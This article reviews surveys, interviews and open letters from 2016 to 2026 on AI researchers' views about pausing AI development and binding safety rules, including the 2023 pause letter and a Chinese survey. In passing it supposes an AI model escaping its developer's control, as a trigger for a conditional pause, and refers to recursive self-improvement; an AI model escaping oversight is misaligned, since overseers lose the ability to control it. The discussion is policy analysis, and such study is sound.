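# What AI researchers and engineers think of pausing AI development and of binding safety rules

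## What is being asked, and of whom

Since 2016, surveys, interviews and open letters have gathered the opinions of AI researchers and engineers on what companies and governments should do about the risks of AI. Two questions come up again and again. One is whether some part of AI development should stop, for a time or indefinitely. The other is whether the law should make developers follow safety rules. The answers need not match. Somebody who thinks a stop would be unworkable, or would throw away too many benefits, may still want the law to force companies to test their models before they sell them. Most practitioners who answered such surveys through 2025 rejected a halt, and many wanted stronger rules. ("Practitioner" here means anyone whose work is AI research or engineering, in a university, a company or elsewhere.)

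Practitioners know things that outsiders have to take on trust, such as how well safety tests work and what an unreleased model can do. Companies still need them to build the next model, so a large enough group could slow a project by refusing to work, regardless of the law. People who argue about policy also quote them. For example, an article on the news site Common Dreams about an AI bill included a warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but said that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that within a decade above 10%.

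Researchers' and engineers' closeness to the work is also a reason to treat their opinions with care. An engineer's salary, shares and career may depend on the work that a pause would stop. Others have an incentive to support restraint, since a safety researcher's funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously, and a leading company may gain from rules that its smaller rivals find hard to meet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argued in September 2026 that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. His argument is about companies, so it doesn't establish what their employees think. Someone can also be skilled at training models without being a good judge of treaties.

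### Halt, pause, slowdown, conditional pause

A *halt* stops a specified kind of AI development with no fixed end date, often until some condition is met. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a strict version, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think might take decades. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers catastrophe the likely result of the present course.

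A *pause* has a time limit. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, was for six months. People who favour stopping care a lot about how long it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for stopping for decades, concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough.

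In a *slowdown*, or *pacing*, development continues, but deliberately slower than it could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and other major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A *conditional pause* is a commitment to stop if a stated trigger occurs, such as a test showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Making the commitment doesn't immediately stop development, and a person can support it while expecting the trigger never to occur.

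People can also support building the means to halt AI development without supporting a halt. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt on demand an "Off Switch", and they think building it should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, similarly asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for a slowdown now. The worry behind it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same.

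Proposals with the same name can differ widely in scope. A stop to all AI development would cover a hospital's image-reading software as well as the largest chatbots. A stop to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most mental tasks, would cover only work that aims there, and people disagree about which work that is. A stop to frontier training runs, the long computations that produce the biggest models, falls between the two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" of this kind, which would use control of computing power to block only runs above agreed safety thresholds. Most university researchers never carry out such a run, so a pause that narrow would not affect their own projects. The *International Agreement* goes further and would prohibit some research, a step it acknowledges is controversial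 and "normally a bad idea".

The stop could be enforced by the company itself, by one government, or by many governments under a treaty. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hodak objected to the policing, so a person who shares his objection could accept the same pause if inspectors only had to watch a few hundred data centres.

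A survey can count the same person as a supporter or an opponent of a pause depending on the question, even if the person's views stay the same. Lena, an invented respondent, trains language models at a mid-sized software company. She opposes a stop to all AI development because she thinks her firm's translation tool harms nobody. She also opposes a six-month pause on the largest training runs in her own country, because she expects rivals abroad to carry on. She supports the same pause if every major country joins and each can check on the others. She also supports slower progress and a promise to stop if a model escapes its developer's control.

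Real respondents' support for a pause also depends on its terms. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal vote on a forum of the "rationalist" community, long interested in AI risk, listed many versions separately. Pausing now "if it is done globally" drew the strongest support, while pausing in one country alone drew almost none. Voters strongly backed a pause after a major disaster, moderately backed a shutdown of several decades, and strongly opposed never building AGI. Only about thirty people voted, all of them volunteers, so the result can't be generalized to any larger group. The gap between support for a global pause and a unilateral one is still striking among people who largely agree about the danger. *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 CBS News poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

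Published results often don't separate these positions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. That figure includes both people who would be content with a somewhat slower pace and people who want the work to end. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers disagreed that developers should build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted full speed. Such disagreement is a weaker position still, since someone who thinks the present speed is about right could share it.

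### From voluntary commitments to licences

"Regulation" is at least as vague a word as "pause". *Mandatory governance*, or *binding rules*, means safety requirements that developers must obey by law. Voluntary commitments are promises that a company can withdraw. The measures below run roughly from lightest to heaviest, and a law can make any of the practices among them mandatory.

| Measure | What the developer does | Who can stop a model |
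|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keeps a promise of its own, such as testing for dangerous abilities | The developer |
| Reporting duty | Tells a regulator or the public about its models, tests and safety plans | Nobody, by this measure alone |
| Audit | Lets outsiders check its models or procedures | Nobody, unless the law attaches a penalty to failure |
| Incident report | Tells an authority when something has gone wrong | Nobody, though a report may lead to an order |
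| Licence | Obtains a permit before it builds or sells models above a set level | The licensing authority |
| Pre-release approval | Submits each model for a decision before release | The approving authority, model by model |

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines several of these duties. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that does not comply and can require it to withdraw a model from the market. But no company needs the Commission's permission to train or release a general-purpose model. An engineer could support all of these rules and still oppose licensing, which would make such permission necessary, and many of the arguments about "regulation" are about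 licensing.

Company practices can also become law. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues describe a simple sequence in which companies try different practices, the best ones become customary, standards bodies write them down, and legislators put the standards into law. They add that the steps often overlap in reality. They also asked specialists how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies that aim to build AGI should do. About 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

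Those very high numbers measure support for the practices, and a respondent who thinks every company should commission an audit may not want a government to compel it. The same specialists were less supportive of a duty to notify a state actor before deployment, which averaged 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for risk assessment. The statement that companies should avoid jumps in capability, which bears directly on the pace of progress, drew the most disagreement, at only 16.2%.

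Other surveys do not name a practice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion, asks people how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Somebody who wants incident reports and somebody who wants licences can both answer 7. Press coverage is also imprecise. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*, presents the July 2026 staff statement as part of a shift from voluntary commitments toward formal governance. That may describe the mood correctly, but the signatories ask a government to help develop tools and spell out no duty that a company would have to obey.

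### Which practitioners

Surveys most often sample *conference authors*, because published papers list names and usually email addresses. This group includes leading figures, doctoral students, and many people whose research has little to do with frontier models. *Members of professional societies* overlap with this group. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community, 475 people responded. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

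*Engineers in industry* build and maintain AI products, often without publishing anything, so a list of authors will miss most of them. *Staff of frontier companies* are the small part of industry that works at the companies developing the most capable models. They see the most of this work and have the most to lose if it stops. Not all of them are practitioners in the strict sense. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, include chief executives and a chief strategy officer. *AI safety specialists* study how to prevent harm from AI, in companies, universities and nonprofits. Schuett and colleagues drew on specialists in safety and governance, who were unlikely to dislike safety practices.

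Researchers' answers seem to vary with their employer, and not always in the expected direction. In that survey, respondents from the AGI companies agreed with the statements more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a related divide. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier-company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Two surveys a year apart can therefore give different results just because one reached more company staff.

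### Surveys, interviews and open letters

Every survey draws its respondents from a list of people called the *sampling frame*. The largest recurring survey of AI researchers uses people who have published at leading venues, and the 2023 round covered six venues. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that this round went to around 20,000 people and had a *response rate* of 15%, meaning the share of those contacted who took part. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%, while Schuett and colleagues heard from 51 of the 92 experts they invited, or 55%. But a high response rate does not make up for a narrow frame. Schuett and colleagues picked their 92 by hand for their expertise, so their results describe that group of specialists.

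A low response rate causes *nonresponse bias* only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate concern among researchers. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying participants, sending repeated reminders and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. It also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that women took part at about 66% of the general rate. Such checks help, but a sample can match the field in gender and country and still differ from it on whether to pause. Some later surveys allow a more direct numerical test for this bias.

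Most questions use an *agreement scale*, typically five or seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Reports tend to combine the steps on each side, so "62% agree" may include many people who agreed only somewhat. The middle option is also ambiguous, because it includes people who have weighed both sides and people who have never thought about the question.

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or introduced. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls of the US public from 2026. The share who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and each poll used different words. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole range, because the polls also reached different people on different dates. To isolate the effect of wording, a survey team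 has to give different versions of a question to random parts of one sample, as AI Impacts does. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment in which people saw examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated that result, and questions about policy may be less sensitive to framing than questions about tiny probabilities.

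*Interviews* cover fewer people than surveys but give more of their reasoning. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern it. They were leading figures at a handful of institutions, so the result can't be read as the view of 80% of AI researchers.

An open letter counts only the people who signed it, leaving out those who read it and refused, those who never saw it, and those who agreed but feared for their jobs. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are therefore good evidence that many insiders agree with it, but they don't show what share do. The signers also did not all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily,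 before the US government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

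## Before the 2023 pause proposal: researchers' views on governance, 2016 to 2022

None of the four main surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2022 asked about a pause, and survey teams had little reason to ask until the open letter of March 2023. The surveys covered safety research, publication, military work and, in one case, government regulation. Their results are dated, because the last survey closed in August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents were thinking about much weaker systems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers in 2016 expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, but AI systems have already done so.

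### More safety research

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They got 352 responses, a rate of 21%. Most of their questions were about when machines would reach particular abilities, but they also asked how much society should prioritize "AI safety research" compared with the present. They defined this as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Their examples ranged from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. About half of the respondents wanted more of it. (The paper gives 48% in its text and 47% in its table of results, and a later recount gives 49%.)

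AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the same question to people who had published at the 2021 conferences. The team contacted about 4,271 people and heard from 738, or 17%. This time 69% wanted more safety research.

| How much should society prioritize AI safety research? | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
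| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The share answering "more" did not change. The growth was in "much more", which more than doubled, while "about the same" shrank by nearly half. The rise is more impressive because the question asks for a comparison with current efforts, so somebody with a fixed idea of the right amount of safety research should have become less likely to ask for more as the field grew.

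It is less clear why opinion moved. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, although the average rose from 9% to 14%. Views on how soon to work on safety changed more. Both surveys included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system pursuing a goal may wreck anything people care about that the goal leaves out. In 2016, 70% thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 8% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. By 2022 these figures were 82% and 27%.

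Some of the change may be due to who answered, because the two surveys sampled authors who had published in different years. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found that the respondents had fewer citations and about two and a half fewer years in the field. They considered these differences small, but respondents and non-respondents could still have held different opinions.

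In autumn 2019, between these two surveys, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% of the 284 people who saw it wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Their survey defined safety research differently, as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend, and it no longer listed long-term existential risk among the examples. An engineer who dismisses the risk of extinction could easily want more robust software. Zhang and colleagues say that the new definition may explain the difference from 2016, so the three figures are weak evidence that opinion jumped before 2019 and then stayed flat. AI Impacts also warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own. It is therefore safer to track change from the 2016 and 2022 figures,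 and then from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

### Publication, trust and refusal in 2019

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the fullest record of what machine learning researchers thought about governance before the pause debate. The team emailed 3,030 people between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Most had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the rest had taken part in the 2016 survey. Respondents had a one in ten chance of winning a $250 gift card, and 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each person saw only some of the questions, so most results are based on 100 to 450 answers.

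The team also looked up 446 people who had not replied. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be doctoral students (33% against 20%). Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of bias, which seems fair for most of their questions, but the survey is more informative about universities than about companies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers another part of the questionnaire, reports that respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, so most of them expected the most powerful systems to be decades away.

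Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to carefully manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years. Bias in criminal justice was rated highest, at 2.59, just ahead of the safety of self-driving cars and the prevention of critical system failures. Competition between the United States and China was rated lowest by a wide margin, at 1.77, whereas the American public had rated it 2.52 in a 2018 poll. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risk from this competition was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

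The team asked whether research institutions should adopt a form of *pre-publication review* in which senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing any work with some chance of causing harm. The discussion could lead to a real decision, such as withholding part of the research. Respondents had to take into account the time this would take researchers. A majority, 59%, agreed, though only 20% agreed strongly, and about a third disagreed. The question was topical because OpenAI had announced a text generator called GPT-2 earlier that year and, citing possible misuse, held back the full version for eight months. Most respondents (84%) said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

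Holding back a model slows its spread, so supporting review means supporting mild restraint. But the institutions would review their own work, and nobody outside could overrule them.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust each of various organizations to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape advanced AI. A score of 1 meant "not too much trust" and 2 meant "a fair amount". The public's scores come from the 2018 poll of 2,000 US adults, which used slightly different wording.

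| Organization | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body, like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
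| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

The survey paper points out that researchers gave their highest scores to bodies with little power over AI. The European Union is a partial exception, since it later passed the AI Act. A respondent who gave the US government less than 1 might still have wanted a law, but would have had reason to worry about who would administer it. International agreement looks even harder. Respondents who took their first degree in China gave the Chinese government an average score of 1.30, compared with 0.14 from those who took theirs in the United States, though these averages come from only 14 and 27 people.

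The firmest opinions in the survey were about weapons. The team asked 306 respondents whether they supported researchers in their own country developing lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire by themselves once a person has activated them. Of these respondents, 58% were strongly opposed, another 16% were moderately opposed, and about 7% were in favour. Academics and industry researchers gave almost identical answers. Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organization took up such work. Of all 306 respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer people objected to other military work, with about 41% opposed to building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 14% opposed to developing software for military logistics.

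Respondents supported stopping one line of work, autonomous weapons. In the terms used earlier, this is close to a halt, since they were not asking for a temporary break. They would also have enforced it partly themselves, by refusing to take part. Many researchers were willing to rule out work because of its purpose, so it would be wrong to read later opposition to a pause as a belief that research should never stop.

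The result doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI, though. Autonomous weapons are built to kill, while general-purpose models have many uses, most of them harmless. Most respondents could also turn down a weapons project and continue their usual research, but a broad halt could end that research. And respondents could say they would resign without having to do it. In one real case, in 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The petition seems to have been enough, although signing one is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. In the 2019 survey, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

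### Catastrophe and regulation in the 2022 metasurvey

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, on 32 contested statements for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They recruited openly, through a professional mailing list, Twitter, personal emails, and flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the team reports on the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met this standard. Of these 327, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 73% were academics. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

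Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed or weakly agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a disaster before 2100 "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly call it plausible. But some respondents complained that all-out nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have accepted a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates the share who were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make "decisions" at all. Twenty-three percent of respondents thought such a disaster plausible and also expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, a view held by 87% overall.

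The figure became famous the next spring, when Stanford University's AI Index reprinted results from the survey. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) attributed the view to "a third of researchers" and the finding to Stanford. Fewer than 120 people had agreed, all of them in one branch of AI.

A second figure lost more of its meaning as others repeated it. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) correctly reported that 41% of these researchers thought NLP should be regulated. Futurism changed this to 41% who thought that "AI should be regulated", and Improve the News' *Survey* cited "41% of researchers" in an argument for a pause. But the researchers had agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of *NLP systems*, which to a researcher in 2022 could have meant translation software and search engines. A statement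 about "AI" would also have brought to mind face recognition and weapons, and might well have drawn more support.

Even so, this is the only one of the four surveys to ask directly whether governments should regulate, and most of those who took a side said no. Michael and colleagues had meant the statement to be weak, covering any regulation at all, and they read the result as general scepticism. That reading is reasonable but not certain, because respondents asked whether the statement covered development or only deployment, and whether general laws on matters such as data privacy counted. Someone who supported privacy law but saw no need for special rules on language software might have disagreed with the statement.

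Of the same respondents, 74% said private firms had too much influence over the field's direction, and 59% thought it unethical to build and release a system that people could easily use for harm. Both majorities must overlap with the majority against regulation, so some researchers wanted restraint from companies or colleagues but did not want governments to impose it.

The survey was a "metasurvey" because the team also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers. After each group of statements, respondents estimated what share of the field would agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands and compared the averages with the actual results. Some were far off, such as the guess that 47% of the field believed scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17%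 did. The average guess on regulation was accurate, but individual guesses varied widely, and 31% of respondents expected fewer than a fifth of their colleagues to be in favour. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors.

Mistakes like these could also affect what researchers do. An engineer who wrongly thinks almost nobody else wants regulation has a reason to keep quiet about wanting it, and if enough people make the same mistake, support for regulation can look much rarer than it is.

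### What nobody had asked

The rise from 49% to 69% in the share of respondents who wanted more safety research doesn't necessarily mean that support grew for slowing AI down or regulating it. A government can fund more safety research without passing any rules for developers, and a company can hire more safety researchers while training its next model as fast as before. Some people want safety research because they hope it will make a slowdown unnecessary, while others may see it as the first step towards strict laws, and both groups would have answered "more".

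The question about managing 13 issues has a similar problem. It grouped "tech companies and governments", so a high score could mean support for a law or for better company policy. Only one item named a legal instrument, a treaty to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, and it scored 2.47 out of 3. That score is evidence of support for binding rules, but again only on weapons.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey asked researchers to imagine slower progress over the previous decade. The median respondent thought AI capabilities would have advanced 25% less with half as much research effort, and 60% less if the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The team wanted to find out what drives progress and did not ask whether slower progress would have been better.

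## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the first polls about it

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Within about a week of the letter, pollsters had asked the US public and a mixed group of researchers, engineers and others in China about the idea. In the US poll, 69% supported a six-month pause, compared with 33% in the Chinese survey, but the questions and the kinds of people surveyed were different.

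### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The proposed pause was narrow. It covered training but not use, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4. It also affected only companies able to train a model stronger than GPT-4, "a very small pool of actors" according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A university group working on medical images could have carried on.

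The length of the pause was less clear. Six months was a minimum, and the letter also included the condition that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Read strictly, that describes an open-ended halt, because work would resume only when somebody had established that it was safe. Signatories could have had either a six-month pause or an open-ended halt in mind.

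FLI wanted two kinds of work to go on in the meantime. Companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing them, and any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers to build, at a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
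- watermarking and similar systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

A government could adopt every measure on this list without a pause, and practitioners still argue about how the measures and a pause relate. The letter asked for both, so a signature doesn't show which one the signer cared about more.

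The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and now gives a total of 31,810. Most of the signatories were not practitioners, but FLI's list of prominent signatories includes well-known AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list includes nobody who gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that the companies mostly kept quiet at first.

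### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who replied within days in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harm companies were already causing, including exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power. They rejected the letter but wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce.

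FLI replied that people could work on present and future harms together, and that it had supported laws against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, wrote that harm to people alive today "should not be put aside", and that he did not share many of the views published about very long-term risks. Neither reply fully answers the objection that the letter would shift public attention whatever its signers believed.

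Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the pause itself. In their conversation *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023), LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research and development. Ng thought that competing laboratories would never slow down voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, several of which were also on FLI's list.

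The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests, since both thought competition was the obstacle to a pause. FLI suggested that companies would like a pause but felt unable to take one alone. Bengio admitted that he had little hope of persuading them, and suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation so that every company would face the same rules. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether governments should step in when companies can't coordinate.

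LeCun's distinction between research and products is also hard to apply here. Later in the same conversation, he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development. By that description, the training runs FLI wanted to stop counted as product development, where he accepted some regulation. He would still have acted much later than FLI, by withdrawing a product after a small trial had revealed real harm.

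Ng and LeCun also thought six months was too short to matter. They expected AI to take decades to match human intelligence, and Ng asked what good six months could do if it took fifty years. LeCun compared the safety debate to designing seat belts before anyone has invented the car. Yet in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), Ng also argued that a pause would slow down valuable innovations. Both claims can hold if better models bring benefits immediately while the serious dangers are far away. Much of their case therefore depends on their forecast that those dangers are distant.

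FLI conceded that building the institutions on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would create the political will to start. It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying six months was too short. These replies are in tension, because a pause long enough to finish the governance work might also be long enough for a rival to catch up.

Critics also complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and pausing runs above some threshold, but the letter didn't set one.

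Eighteen current and former presidents of AAAI and its president-elect took a position between these in a separate letter that spring. They asked researchers to do more on safety and governments to "insightfully regulate applications", but did not mention a pause. One signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell University, had also signed FLI's letter.

### Why people signed

Many people who signed FLI's letter did not expect or even want the pause, which makes Selman's two signatures less surprising. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus others connected to MIT. They heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them.

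Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One professor hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

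All the respondents thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market. They disagreed about what to do. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, but wanted regulators to be able to inspect its training data and methods. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. Vardi and two others raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Another signatory, James Koppel, thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

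These 37 people chose to reply, and some were professors of law or other subjects outside AI, so their answers can't be generalized to all the signatories. The answers do show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause. It seems to be a better measure of support for slowing down and for some kind of regulation.

### Yi Zeng's survey in China

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics, signed the letter. Several other AI experts in mainland China and Hong Kong also backed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, while some practitioners said the letter was spreading fear. Zeng told the journalist Shen Qiusha (2023) that companies were rushing into large models before anyone had prepared for the risks. He thought a six-month pause was worth trying but too short.

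Zeng and three colleagues surveyed other people in China about the pause. Their survey appears to be the earliest to ask the same respondents about both a pause and mandatory governance. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports the responses of 566 people from most of China's provinces, who had answered an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. The percentages below come from that report, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

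| View of the pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Remainder, which the report does not explain | 6.9% | 39 |

Others usually cite the 27% figure, but it leaves out the 32 people who wanted a *broader* pause. Including them brings support to 33%, slightly more than the share opposed. The fourth answer is ambiguous because someone who favors a pause but expects companies to cheat could choose it, as could someone who thinks the idea is silly. Some respondents wrote that the call for a pause was "just a show".

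Only some of the 566 respondents worked in AI, but at least 129 did. This minimum comes from the report's results for each field, which are given as percentages. The smallest group that could produce both of the main percentages for people who work on large models is 70, and the smallest that fits the figure for other AI and machine learning professionals is 59.

In both of these groups, more than 27% supported one of the two pauses, which was not much lower than in other fields. Large-model practitioners were also more likely than others to oppose a pause. Of them, 45.71% did, which is 32 people if there were only 70 large-model practitioners. The report also gives 45.71% as the share of opponents who worked on large models, but that must be a mistake, because no whole number out of 173 opponents comes to 45.71%.

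The survey team also asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model "used in social services", and 90.81% said yes. The share was 81.43% among large-model practitioners and 93.22% among other AI professionals. Even among those who opposed the pause, 82.66% supported the framework.

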